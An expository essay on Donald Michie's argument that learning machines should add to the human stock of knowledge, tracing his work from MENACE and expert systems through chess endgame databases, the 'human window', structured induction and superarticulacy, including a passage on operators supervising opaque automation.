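# Donald Michie's argument that machines should add to human knowledge as well as to software

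## The proposal in brief and the background it needs

Donald Michie (1923–2007), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research in Britain, held that a machine that learns should both perform well and pass on what it has learned to people. A program that outperforms every human at some task adds to what Michie called the "stock of software", the programs a society has that can perform tasks, whether or not anyone understands how they work. The "stock of knowledge" is what people themselves understand and can apply, teach and build on. The program adds to this stock only if people can learn what the program has learned.

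The proposal comes from two publications. In a 1988 conference paper on the next five years of machine learning, Michie set out three criteria for learning machines: weak, strong and ultra-strong. The ultra-strong criterion requires the machine to teach, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends it as a central objective for machines that do scientific research. The idea of adding to two stocks, human knowledge and software, came later. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1991 article for it, "Machine Intelligence and the Human Window". A journal digest from that year, *Contemporary Systems and Cybernetics*, lists the article as ten pages long and published in *Applied Artificial Intelligence*.

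### Donald Michie

Michie came to computing through codebreaking. He had a scholarship to read classics at Oxford, but early in 1943 he went looking for war work and tried to enrol on a Japanese course for intelligence officers. He had been misinformed about the course, and trained in cryptography instead. Six weeks later Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, recruited him to work on "Tunny", a German teleprinter cipher. There he got to know Alan Turing and the statistician Jack Good. Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, describes out-of-hours meetings at which the three discussed chess-playing machines and the prospect of a machine that could learn. (Stephen Muggleton was later Michie's doctoral student, and much of the work that followed from the 1988 criteria is his.)

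After the war Michie took a doctorate in mammalian genetics, then returned to machines around 1960. He had no computer available, so in 1961 he built a learning machine for noughts and crosses out of 304 matchboxes, one for each distinct position the machine could face on its turn. Each box held beads whose colours stood for different moves. To get the machine's move, the operator found the box for the current position, shook it, and saw which bead rolled into a marked corner. After a win, the operator put the played beads back and added three more of the same colour to each box used. After a draw the operator added one, and after a loss the operator removed the played beads. Good moves became more likely and bad ones disappeared. Michie played the best strategy against the machine, and after about twenty games the two were drawing consistently. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial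 and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, call it the earliest system for reinforcement learning, or learning from reward and punishment. It is also a small example of the problem that occupied Michie later, because anyone could open the boxes and count the beads, but the counts were not advice on how to play.

Michie directed a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh from 1965. He founded the Turing Institute in Glasgow in 1983 with Peter Mowforth and Tim Niblett. The institute did research and sold services to industry. It closed in 1994 after several years of money trouble. The 1988 criteria and the 1991 article date from the Glasgow years, when much of Michie's work was on expert systems.

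### Expert systems, induction and endgame tables

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a specialised field and can explain that advice. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, described how such systems are usually built. One part, the knowledge base, holds a large number of rules of the form "if the situation is such, do or conclude this". The other part, the inference engine, finds the rules whose "if" part fits the current facts, picks one, carries out its "then" part, and repeats the process with the updated facts. When the user asks why, the system displays the rules it used, in order. Early examples were Dendral, in chemistry, and MYCIN, in medicine. Michie considered explanation part of the definition, and wrote that a system that decided well but could not explain itself in terms an expert could relate to might be a valuable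 product but belonged in another category.

At first the rules came from interviews, in which an engineer tried to get a specialist's skill into words. This was slow and expensive. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, called it the bottleneck of applied artificial intelligence, and Michie reckoned in the mid-1980s, after nearly ten years of such work, that at most ten systems were earning money. His laboratory's tests suggested a reason: the more complex a skill is, the larger the share of it that experts exercise by intuition and cannot put into words. But experts do manage to train apprentices, mostly by showing them well-chosen examples.

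In rule induction, a machine derives general rules from examples, as an apprentice does. Michie's group built on ID3, a program by the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan. Each example is a list of attributes (properties with a definite value, such as "temperature: high") together with the correct verdict. ID3 finds a rule that fits every example in a small working set. It then tries the rule on the remaining examples, adds the ones the rule gets wrong to the working set, and induces a new rule from scratch. A hard problem can take about twenty rounds.

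ID3 produces a decision tree, a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict, like the fault-finding chart in a washing machine manual. A tree of this sort is equivalent to nested "if … then … else" statements, so, as Michie pointed out, it is already a program that a computer can run. That does not guarantee that a person can learn anything by reading it.

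A logical rule can express conditions that are awkward to express in a decision tree, because it can contain variables and relations between objects. For example, a chess position with three pieces can be written as six numbers: the file (column) and rank (row) of the white king, then of the white rook, then of the black king. The line `illegal(A, B, C, D, C, E)` is then a complete rule. It covers every position in which the rook and the black king share a file, because C appears in both the third and the fifth place. A tree that can only test one coordinate at a time has to branch eight ways on the rook's file and then test the black king's file in every branch. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is rule induction in which both the learned result and the background knowledge supplied to the learner take this logical form.

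Many of Michie's experiments took their examples from chess endgames, because a computer can supply the right answers there. An endgame database is a table that gives the correct result for every position with a given set of pieces. To build one, a program starts from the positions in which one side is checkmated and works backwards. A position from which White can move into a checkmate is a win in one. If every move Black has leads to a position White wins, that position is a win for White too. The program repeats this until it finds no new wins, and the remaining positions are draws. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King)* (1994) is a public example. It has 28,056 positions (mirror images and rotations count once), each marked as a draw or with the number of moves White needs to win, from zero to sixteen. Researchers used such tables as a source of examples and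 as an "oracle" to check the rules the machine produced.

### A table and a rule that do the same job

A small problem illustrates the difference between the two stocks. A white king, a white rook and a black king are placed at random on a chessboard. Each piece can stand on any of 64 squares, so there are 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 placements. Some of these could not occur in a game with White to move, and the task is to identify them.

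One solution is a table with 262,144 entries, each reading "legal" or "illegal". Another is a rule. The placement is illegal if two pieces stand on the same square, if the kings stand next to each other, or if the black king is in check. (Black may not end a turn in check, so it cannot be in check when White is about to move.) With a rook as the only other piece, "in check" means that the rook and the black king share a file or a rank and the white king is not between them. Simple counting shows how much of the table each condition accounts for:

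| Placement | Number |
|---|---|
| Two or more pieces on one square | 12,160 |
| Otherwise, kings on neighbouring squares | 26,040 |
| Otherwise, black king in check | 48,776 |
| Legal | 175,168 |
| Total | 262,144 |

The figure for legal positions agrees with an exhaustive computation in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), a paper on building game-playing neural networks.

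A computer gives the same answers whether it uses the table or the rule, so no performance test could distinguish the two, and either will do as software. But anyone who knows how the pieces move can learn the rule in a minute and teach it to someone else, while nobody is going to learn the table. Even a pupil who forgets that the white king can shield the black one will go wrong on only 1,120 placements, less than half of one per cent. If a queen replaces the rook, the pupil only has to add that check can also come along diagonals, whereas the table has to be recomputed.

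A chess player can also go through the three conditions and be satisfied that nothing is missing, but nobody can check a big table this way. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) worked with a table covering some hundred million positions of king and two bishops against king and queen. The only way they knew to validate it was to build a second table from scratch and compare the two.

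The rule follows from the laws of chess, but it is surprisingly hard to recover from examples, which made it a good test. Muggleton, Michie and two colleagues posed the problem in 1989, and according to Imperial College London's *Learning rules from chess databases* it became a standard trial for ILP systems. The learner receives only rows of six numbers, each labelled legal or illegal. For example, the row 7 6 3 7 3 8 is illegal because the rook (file 3, rank 7) checks the black king (file 3, rank 8).

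In the 1995 paper *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie reported how people and programs fared. People who looked at the raw rows for several hours found no meaningful pattern. Jane Mitchell, a professional data analyst at Strathclyde University, found the complete and correct rule, but she needed statistical tools and two days of hard work. Decision trees induced from 700 examples scored no better than 67 per cent, the score from answering "legal" every time. Michie and his colleague Michael Bain then gave the tree-builder fifteen more attributes, the differences between each pair of the six numbers. Accuracy rose to about 98 per cent, but each tree had some 40 to 50 nodes, and Michie called them bulky and opaque. An ILP program, trained on sets of only 100 examples, had earlier produced rules that were short and clear but incomplete. The best set of rules was right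 91 per cent of the time.

The trees were at least as accurate as the logical rules, so someone choosing software would probably take a tree. Michie thought the rules were better to give to a person. This was his own judgement of how they read, and he reported no test of whether readers learned more from them. His judgement is still plausible, because a reader can understand an incomplete rule and add what is missing.

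The example is favorable to the idea for two reasons. First, the rule is short partly because chess players already have the word "check". A learner without that concept would need it spelled out, including the role of the white king. How much a rule teaches depends on what the pupil already knows. Second, this table happens to have a short rule behind it. A table of how many moves White needs to force mate with the same three pieces is much harder to reduce to rules. Quinlan obtained a complete and correct set of rules for that table in 1994, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository notes that the rules programs induce for it are typically complex. Any club player can win with king and rook by driving the black king to the edge of the board. That method is easy to teach, but a player can't use it to work out whether a given position takes eleven moves or twelve.

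## To 1982: why a correct program can be useless to the people who rely on it

In the early 1970s Michie did not yet distinguish between knowledge a machine can use and knowledge a person can use. Michie (1973) reviewed the first twenty-five years of artificial intelligence in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*, and concluded that a program for an intelligent task is a theory of that task. "Algorithms, then, are theories," he wrote. On this view an endgame program is a piece of chess theory, whether or not any chess player can read it.

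The article also explained what knowledge is for. A problem-solver needs enough of it for the answer to follow in principle, and any further knowledge reduces the search. One of Michie's examples was a puzzle by the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard and the solver tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. Trial and error is hopeless, and even worse on a larger board. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. The task is therefore impossible on a board of any even size. Knowing this spares both a machine and a person the search, and the person can explain it to a friend in half a minute.

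Not every piece of knowledge in a program is this easy to pass on, and Michie touched on the consequences at the end of the article. In June 1972 a working party met at Lake Como, under the auspices of the Rockefeller Foundation, to consider how large computer systems might develop. It imagined networks that ran a city's electricity, traffic, police and banks and eventually made plans of their own. City dwellers might come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. Michie listed some countermeasures: procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that understand other programs, and lastly programs to teach the users, an idea he did not develop there. The field was optimistic, and most of the 67 British and American computer scientists in one poll expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual life rather than make it atrophy.

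### The masters at Toronto

By 1977 Michie had an example of a program that contained complete knowledge of a subject but had no way to convey it. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed a table of about four million entries for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen wins from nearly every starting position, and chess masters can ordinarily do so against any human defender. At a computing congress in Toronto, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly played the queen's side against Thompson's table and could not win.

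Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, quote Michie's report of what happened next. The masters wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, and neither Thompson nor the program could tell them. The table contained the best move for every position but no ideas, themes or goals. Michie concluded that the program had "no conceptual interface".

This made it hard to keep treating every working algorithm as a theory. The table was complete and correct, but two strong players who had repeatedly failed to beat it could learn from it only by playing on and guessing.

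### The human window

Michie (1982) gave his general account of the problem in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, published in the *Computer Journal* that February. He began by observing that a programmer can trade memory against calculation. For a task such as an endgame there is, in his words, "a spectrum of equally complete and correct machine representations". At one end is the table, which needs a great deal of memory and hardly any calculation. At the other is a short program that contains only the rules of chess and works out every line of play to the finish. Between them are programs that use concepts, which need some memory and some calculation.

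Whether a person can use a given design depends on what a human mind can store and how fast it works. Muggleton and Michie, in *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, print a set of estimates taken mainly from work in psychology, with errors of around 30 per cent:

| Human capacity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Information through any one input or output channel | 30 bits per second |
| Information a person can explicitly store by the age of 50 | at most 10,000 million bits |
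| Mental discriminations during intellectual work | 18 per second |
| Items in short-term memory | 7 |
| Time to reach a "chunk" in long-term memory | 2 seconds |
| Transfer of a chunk's elements to short-term memory | 3 per second |

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as a unit, such as a familiar arrangement of chess pieces.

Some arithmetic with these figures shows what is wrong with the two extremes, starting with Thompson's table. It takes 24 bits to say where four pieces stand on 64 squares and five or six more to give the move, so a person needs about one second to take in an entry. Four million entries would take 139 eight-hour days, without a pause and with perfect recall after one reading. At about 120 million bits, the table would fill a little over one per cent of a person's estimated lifetime store, which could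 hold about eighty tables of that size. The obstacles are the time it takes to learn the table and the fact that it covers only one ending.

Nobody has to memorise the table. Van Emden and Vellino point out that it could be printed like a telephone directory, so that anyone could look up the right move. They call such a program human-executable because a person can carry it out, but it isn't human-intelligible, since an entry doesn't show why the move is good or how it helps to bring about checkmate.

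The pure search program has the opposite defect. It consists of the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other, so it is easy to understand and to check, but no person can carry it out. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Michie's research project at Edinburgh, gives figures for the much simpler ending of king and pawn against king. A player has about seven moves to consider in each position, and the longest win takes 38 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side). At 18 positions a second, a generous estimate for a person, looking four half-moves ahead takes two and a half minutes, five takes 18 minutes, and six takes more than two hours. The searcher must also remember which moves are still untried at every level, and a short-term memory of seven items soon fills up.

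A concept avoids both problems. Suppose White has a pawn on a4, four moves from promotion, and the white king is too far away to matter. Chess players imagine a square on the board with corners at a4, a8, e8 and e4. With Black to move, the black king will catch the pawn if it can step into this square. Otherwise, the pawn will become a queen. The race lasts eight half-moves, and a full search of it at 18 positions a second would take over four days. Someone who knows the rule needs perhaps two seconds to recall it and another two to apply it.

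Designs of this kind lie in the human window, where the intelligible part of the spectrum overlaps the executable part. Van Emden and Vellino describe two ways to get there. The first starts from the table and groups positions that call for the same move, provided that the group has features a person can recognise. The second starts from the search program and divides the ending into stages with their own goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge, so that each stage needs only a short search. Neither is sure to work for a given task, and Michie held that researchers first had to find out whether the task had a human window.

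For a time, programmers also had an economic reason to look for the middle of the spectrum. Michie (1982), in *High-Road and Low-Road Programs*, described a class of problems, including transport scheduling and stock control, for which every sufficiently short program is too slow and every sufficiently fast one too large. Programmers had mostly left these problems alone, partly because a human expert could usually find an acceptable approximation. If memory and processing power are both expensive, the cheapest machine that can do the job will tend to run one of the concept-based designs. But van Emden and Vellino note that every computer on the market can now store the queen-and-rook table. Hardware keeps getting cheaper while human limits stay the same, so programmers have less and less economic reason to stay inside the window, and people who want intelligible programs have to ask for them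 separately.

### Quinlan's trees

Quinlan's experiments showed that rule induction does not automatically lead into the window, even though it replaces a huge table with a compact set of questions. He applied ID3 to the ending of king and rook against king and knight, to decide whether the side with the knight was lost within two half-moves, and then within three. The correctness of the result was not in doubt, because he could draw on every possible position, and a tree that classifies them all correctly replaces the table without making any predictions that could turn out wrong. According to Shapiro, the trees also ran five times as efficiently as the best handwritten descriptions.

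Chess experts could not understand the rules that earlier work on induction had produced. Shapiro took this as the starting point for his thesis, and complained that the work had led to "machine-oriented rules opaque to the user".

A tree that sorts a few hundred examples is tiny beside a table of four million entries, and anyone can execute it by answering one question after another. It can still be hard to understand, because ID3 chooses each question for how well it sorts the examples, and such a question need not correspond to anything a player thinks about. A tree also has to repeat the same group of questions in several branches whenever different routes lead to the same consideration, which scatters a single idea across the tree. A reader who recognises no groups in a tree of forty questions has to keep forty separate things in mind, when short-term memory is estimated to hold seven.

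Induction does not always end this way. Shapiro cites the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski's work on soya bean diseases, in which a program derived diagnostic rules from a file of examples. The rules were much more accurate than a comparable set built by interviewing specialists, and human experts could understand them and check them in their heads. Shapiro attributes this to the problem being only modestly complex.

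Going back to interviewing experts would have been too slow for harder problems. According to Shapiro, an engineer who got one working rule a day from an expert was doing well, and the largest rule bases built this way had not grown much beyond 2,000 rules. One estimate was that a chess grandmaster knows 50,000 patterns. A pattern isn't quite the same as a rule, but collecting that many at one a day would take a single engineer more than two hundred years. Michie's group therefore needed to keep using induction but make its results readable.

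### Structured induction

Shapiro and Tim Niblett, another member of the Edinburgh group, developed a method in which an expert divides the problem before the machine learns anything. In king and pawn against king with Black to move, the question is whether White wins. The expert first names the considerations that decide it: whether the pawn can promote without help, whether it is on the edge of the board, where a win is harder, and whether White can reach a certain known pattern. Two further headings cover pawns on the fifth or sixth rank and pawns on the seventh.

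Each heading becomes a small problem with its own attributes and examples, and ID3 induces a separate tree for it. The tree for the overall question uses the answers as attributes. A reader can treat "the pawn can run" as a single item and look up its definition only when necessary. The top level has five such items, which is within the estimated capacity of short-term memory.

This first ending has 83,622 legal positions, and a complete table supplied the right answers during learning. The second trial was a better test. White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. The task was to say which of the 209,718 legal positions with White to move are wins for White. Shapiro knew of no written account of how to do this, and the chess masters he consulted thought nobody could ever write one, because so much of the skill is beyond conscious inspection.

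For this ending the answers came from people, and the expert was Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion. Shapiro had built an interactive version of ID3 that displayed the current rule, and it worked best when the expert was asked for positions he thought the rule would get wrong. Kopec could supply such positions even though he couldn't have dictated the rule. The finished solution has nine parts on four levels, covering such things as double attacks, threats of mate and checks to the white king. Shapiro then checked the solution against a table that hadn't been used in the learning, and found it correct for every position.

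ID3 could also find a single correct tree for the whole ending from as few as 175 examples, so the benefit of structuring it was legibility. Shapiro's standard was that a rule should be "brain-compatible", meaning that a person can understand it and can check it by applying it mentally to any given case. These are the same two conditions as those of the human window. His thesis includes a tutorial manual for the ending, an early instance of what Michie would soon call knowledge refining. A manual that experts find clear may still fail to teach, but researchers only began to test this in controlled trials, and to look for a measurable "cognitive window", several decades later.

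Structured induction left much of the work to people. Someone had to find the right way to divide the problem, and Shapiro describes his method as a way of "hand-crafting" these structures. The expert had to think of the attributes, and a programmer had to write code for each basic one. Players see patterns on a board that are awkward to describe in an ordinary programming language. Shapiro therefore wrote software that imitated an image-processing machine and treated the board as an eight-by-eight grid of points. To find the squares a king attacks, for example, the program marks the king's square and expands the mark by one square in every direction.

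The machine contributed the exact way in which the considerations combine, with all the exceptions. The masters could not put this into words, so the result added to what people had on paper. But the concepts came from the expert, and the rule was readable largely for that reason. The method does not help if a machine's success depends on a concept that people have no name for yet. Michie and Hayes-Michie worked on this problem from 1986 to 1988, in a project that tried to automate the development of concepts from examples.

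### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Michie used endgames to study a problem that worried him in practice because of safety. His main example came from the Dutch steel company Hoogovens. In a hot strip mill, a slab of steel passes through a series of rollers that make it progressively thinner, and each set has to turn faster than the one before. Errors in speed can stop the whole line, which is very expensive. In 1975 productivity at the mill dropped abruptly after the company had installed a highly automated control system, and an eighteen-month investigation looked for the cause.

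The operators were supposed to watch the computer and override it if something went wrong, but they did not fully understand the theory behind its decisions. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators were at first tempted to intervene when the system was controlling the line more accurately than they could. After they learned to stand back, they failed to step in when they were needed. The mill's productivity fell below that of plants with traditional controls. The existing displays showed only the state of the process. Among other things, the investigators recommended displays that would help operators predict what the automation would do and understand its decisions.

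Michie thought that the same thing could happen in air traffic control, medical diagnosis and nuclear power stations. If engineers write a program with only performance in mind, the people in charge of it will probably be unable to understand its behaviour and therefore unable to supervise it. Shapiro repeated the argument but conceded that lives might also be lost if people did not use advanced automation. A program inside the human window would in theory avoid the choice between the two risks.

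The evidence for this was one steel mill, where output suffered, and its extension to reactors was an analogy. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 is only a partial match. Investigators found that a flood of alarms had confused the operators, who then had difficulty interpreting the data on their displays. But the trouble lay in the instruments and alarms, and no program with inscrutable reasoning was running the plant. Better displays would have helped, and could have done so without teaching anyone a new fact about reactors.

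Much of the safety argument can be met in the same way. An operator who already knows how steel behaves can judge a decision if the system shows what it is about to do and why. An expert system that lists the rules it has used does roughly this. In such cases the system needs to produce readable output, but it doesn't need to teach the operator anything new about steel.

A printed explanation may not be enough, partly because it takes time to read. A person takes in about 300 bits in ten seconds, by Michie's estimate, and a 500-word explanation takes around two minutes to read. Operators who have to act at once therefore need to have learned beforehand how the system makes its decisions and where it is likely to fail. Bainbridge (1983) found a related irony in industrial automation, where a designer may want to eliminate human operators as unreliable but still leave them the tasks that the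 machine cannot do.

A supervisor is in a harder position when the machine contains knowledge that no expert has. A perfect defence could look like a series of mistakes to the masters in Toronto. A supervisor with only their knowledge would have been inclined to overrule good moves, as the operators at Hoogovens were, and displaying the next move would not have prevented this. The supervisor has to learn some of the machine's knowledge to tell an unfamiliar but sound decision from a fault. In this case safety does give a reason to make that knowledge teachable, though perhaps not all of it, because the supervisor may only need to know when the machine's rules stop working. Alternatively, a separate program might do the checking without anyone in the control room learning anything. Michie had put auditing first among his countermeasures in 1973, but somebody would still have to be able to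 judge the auditor.

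## 1980 to 1988: machines as a source of new knowledge for experts

An engineer who interviews a specialist is trying to turn "know-how" into what Michie called "say-how". Specialists are usually confident that they can explain their skill, but Michie thought that for any complex skill most could only supply examples, like Danny Kopec with the rook ending.

In a talk in April 1984, Michie described how a program learns from an expert's decisions. The expert first lists the properties of a case that might matter. Experts do this well but tend to list too many, and the induction program leaves the superfluous ones out of the rule. (Michie suspected that these still served some purpose for the expert, as superstitions do for athletes.) The expert then decides some cases and sees the rule induced from them. She can improve the rule by adding examples, as with Shapiro's interactive program, or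 edit it directly, though Michie reported that this was less common.

The correct answers can also come from a source other than the expert. Helmut Braun, a student at the University of Illinois, built a system to forecast the Dow Jones share index fourteen days ahead. He trained it separately on several years of a professional forecaster's predictions and on what the index had actually done. A program trained on the predictions learns the forecaster's judgement, mistakes included, while one trained on the outcomes might find something the forecaster doesn't know. Michie expected programs trained on outcomes to perform better in general.

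### Superarticulacy

Michie (1986), in *Technology Lecture. The Superarticulacy Phenomenon in the Context of Software Manufacture*, called a program superarticulate if it learns a skill from examples and can then describe the skill better than the expert can. The program does not have to be better than the expert at the task itself. Kopec already knew how to judge the rook ending, and the program gave him a written account of how to do it.

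A readable rule has value beyond running on a computer. Michie called such rules "new and improved codifications" and thought experts would welcome them as reference material. In their final report to the US Army Research Institute in December 1988, Michie and Hayes-Michie used "knowledge refining" to mean making a system generate improved statements of a subject for people to use. They wanted rules that both computers and human brains could interpret. Michie had already gone further in *Automating the synthesis of expert knowledge* (1984), promising programs "automatically guaranteed analysable and executable by machine and human brain alike".

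It is hard to see how a method could guarantee that people will understand what a machine induces. Quinlan's decision tree for the harder of his two rook-against-knight problems was a completely explicit statement of a skill that chess masters have. ID3 induced it in 34 seconds from 715 positions, using 49 attributes that Quinlan had worked out by hand. The tree had 177 nodes, and a chess master who looked at it understood none of it. Michie's remedy was structured induction, which divides a problem into smaller parts, but only readers can judge whether those parts make sense to them.

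### Soya beans, hearts and nuclear fuel

Michie's favourite case was the work of Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky on soya bean diseases, with the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen. They chose 19 common diseases and described each plant by 35 properties. An induction program learned rules from 307 plants with confirmed diagnoses. Jacobsen, who had already published his own classification of the diseases, also produced a set of rules in the traditional way, by dialogue with an engineer.

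Michie gave the results on 376 new plants. Jacobsen's rules diagnosed 83 per cent correctly and got about 64 plants wrong, while the machine's induced rules got one wrong. Jacobsen worked hard to improve his rules and reached 93 per cent. He then adopted the machine's rules as his reference material and was still using them when Michie gave the talk.

These figures compare two sets of written rules, so they do not show that the program diagnosed better than Jacobsen, who might have done much better than 83 per cent with a plant in his hand. Superarticulacy concerns this gap between what an expert can do and what he can put into words, and the case fits Michie's claim well. Jacobsen also made some use of the rules as knowledge, since he preferred them to his own. But a person can consult a reference work for years without absorbing it, and Michie reported no test of how well Jacobsen diagnosed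 plants unaided before and after using the rules.

KARDIO, a system by Ivan Bratko, Igor Mozetič and Nada Lavrač, dealt with heart rhythm disorders. Medical textbooks describe how each simple disorder changes the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. Patients can have several disorders at once, but nobody had systematically described the combinations. Interviewing experts could not fill this gap because they did not have the knowledge either. So Bratko's group wrote a model of the heart's electrical control system and used it to work out what the ECG should look like for each combination. A 1985 version had 587 rules, one for each physiologically possible combination of 25 elementary disorders.

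This result was more ambitious than the soya bean rules, because it recorded something that no specialist had known in full. It also depended on the model of the heart, which not all cardiologists agreed was correct. A doctor could look up an unusual combination in the rules, or have a computer do it, so the program's success is not evidence that any doctor learned to recognise the combinations unaided.

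The third case was W. J. Leech's work at Westinghouse, where rules induced from plant records helped engineers control a process for making nuclear fuel, which improved production. The company would have gained just as much if a computer had applied the rules, so the case is evidence that the rules were useful but little evidence of what the engineers understood.

In 1984 Michie described newer systems, including EARL and WILLARD, that could explain their reasoning on demand, but he again reported only how well they performed. EARL diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers and agreed with the expert it was based on in all 30 test cases. WILLARD forecast severe thunderstorms with rules induced from about 140 examples, and compared well with the national forecasting centre. Michie and Hayes-Michie wrote that induced rules "dramatically" aided users' understanding, and that a pilot study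 of induction as a way to teach children algebra had gone well, but they gave no figures for either.

### Roycroft against the database

Jacobsen could judge the soya bean rules because he knew the subject. Michie wanted to know what would happen in a field too complicated for any expert to master, which he called an "ultra-complex domain". He thought industry had many such domains, such as controlling a process with many variables, but he again used chess endings for his experiments.

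The first was king and two bishops against king and knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position, with the black knight diagonally next to a corner and the black king beside it, and declared that the bishops could not win against it. Chess books repeated this for more than a century. John Roycroft, who edited a magazine on endgames, doubted the claim in print in 1972, and at his suggestion Kenneth Thompson computed a database for the ending. In 1983 the database showed that the bishops win from almost every position, although the win can take 66 moves.

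A tournament game from 1978 shows how little players understood this endgame. The grandmaster David Bronstein had the bishops against Jozsef Pinter, and the database later showed that he started 54 moves from a win. He got to within 35 moves, but then moved his king to c5 instead of the correct square, c4, which set him back ten moves. The game was drawn under the rule that allows fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. By then Bronstein had played 49 moves, 26 of them the best available, and was still about 40 moves from winning. Roycroft thought that Bronstein's general strategy was probably sound, but that one or more vital concepts were missing.

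Roycroft agreed to find out how much of this ending a person could learn. He was a strong player but not a master. An earlier test had shown that he could play the winning side of king and rook against king and knight without error. In October 1984 he began to study the bishops' ending from books and a few sample lines from Thompson, without access to the database. His notes ran to more than 200 pages. In January 1985 he announced he was ready.

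He had to invent most of his concepts because familiar chess ideas were of little help. One was the "box", a block of four squares that the two bishops control between them, so the black king cannot enter it. To drive the king towards the edge, White must move the box up the board. Each bishop is confined to squares of one colour, so the bishops have to swap left and right sides to move the box up one rank. In the database's winning lines, the bishops sometimes retreat far from the action for no apparent reason, but someone who knows about the box can see that they are moving to form the next one.

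The first test ran from 29 March to 30 April 1985. Roycroft played ten positions with the bishops against the database, under tournament conditions except that he could analyse on a second board and ignore the fifty-move rule. Afterwards he had unlimited access to the database and used it to test ideas, mostly "what happens if" questions. He paid special attention to positions about twenty moves from the end, hoping that recognising them would make the earlier play easier. He found several more patterns, including one in which the white king follows the black king across the board while staying on more central squares. He then played ten different positions.

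| | Before using the database | After using it |
|---|---|---|
| Positions won | 8 | 7 |
| Positions abandoned | 2 | 2 |
| Positions interrupted by an error | 0 | 1 |
| Fewest moves needed, as a share of moves played | 38% | 51.4% |

The last row divides the total length of the shortest possible wins by the number of moves Roycroft played. A score of 38 per cent means he took about 2.6 moves for every one the database would have needed, and 51.4 per cent means just under two. In the first test he gave up one position after 70 moves and another after 69. In the second, he had played 105 moves in one position and was nine moves from winning when somebody misplaced a piece. He was receiving his opponent's moves by telephone, and his board no longer matched the computer's.

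Roycroft seems to have learned to win faster, though not more often. Even the gain in speed is uncertain, because the starting positions were different and he had practised a good deal more before the second test. He also pointed out that the percentage was a crude measure. His score in the first test would have been higher if he had given up the two hopeless games immediately. Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that he had partly mastered the ending but could not master all of it. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it is based on twenty games by one player.

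The database showed Roycroft only which moves were best and how far away the win was, and he worked out the box and the other ideas himself. He could then pass them on, and his magazine began publishing descriptions of how to win the ending. Players have since learned from much stronger chess programs in a similar way. Michie wanted a machine that would do more of the work of finding such ideas, preferably in subjects where even someone like Roycroft would make no progress.

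### A 71-move win and three replies

For the next experiment Michie and Hayes-Michie chose a harder ending, king and queen against king and two bishops. The database had again contradicted the accepted view by showing that the queen usually wins. Roycroft wrote to thirteen chess masters and endgame specialists, including the grandmasters John Nunn, Jon Speelman and Jan Timman. He enclosed a win of the maximum length, 71 moves, with best play by both sides, and asked them to describe its main features and suggest names for any patterns they saw. As a model, he showed how he had divided the bishops-against-knight win into five phases.

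Three replied, and Michie and Hayes-Michie printed the replies without names. One saw some recurring features in the play, such as the queen suddenly moving far away to control an important square, but no phases. This respondent thought the white king did little. Another compared the whole win to a sheepdog trial, with the queen as the dog and the king as the man keeping watch. White frees the king in ten moves, squeezes the black pieces for 33, and drives them into a corner in the last 28.

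The longest reply also divided the game into phases, and gave the white king an important part in driving the black king back. It explained many of the individual manoeuvres, all already known to chess players. But its writer could not see how a player would find them in the right order, and suspected that no organised pattern existed. The best players can hardly foresee a tenth of such a win, so they break it into short manoeuvres, which is how people think. "To teach, we shall devise patterns, real or imaginary," the writer added.

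This is a serious objection to knowledge refining. There may be no shorter explanation of why the 71 moves are best than the exhaustive calculation itself. In that case, a program that looks for concepts will find either none or only roughly correct ones. The writer still saw a point in teaching, because a player needs an organised procedure that wins eventually, even if it is slower than the computer's, so an imaginary pattern could be good enough. The writer also thought the most useful thing learned from the computer was that the ending could be won at all, since players who knew this would try to win positions they used to give up as drawn.

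Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed the poor response to awe at the complexity of the problem. That may be right, but some people may have been too busy to reply. No one tested whether the three experts who replied could play the ending, or whether reading their descriptions would help someone play it better. The three gave quite different accounts of the same game, which suggests that the moves alone conveyed little.

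### Programs that invent concepts

Structured induction cannot begin if experts have no concepts for a subject. Muggleton met a mild form of this problem when he built a small program for the opening stage of the bishops-against-knight win, in which White frees a trapped bishop. The program learned from thirteen example sequences of moves and organised them into five stages by itself. Roycroft found the result intuitively correct, but Muggleton had taken the attributes and actions from phrases in Roycroft's commentary, so the program still relied on the expert's vocabulary.

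Muggleton's next program, DUCE, was meant to extend the vocabulary. It starts with a large set of rules, often just the individual examples, and searches for ways to write them more briefly. Suppose one rule says a place is a city if it has a large population, parks, a palace and a cathedral, and another says it is a city if it has a large population, parks and a castle. DUCE can combine these into a single rule that a place is a city if it has a large population, parks and Z, where Z means either a palace with a cathedral or a castle. It then displays Z and prompts the user to name it. In Muggleton's example, the user types "sights". If the user rejects Z instead, DUCE tries something else.

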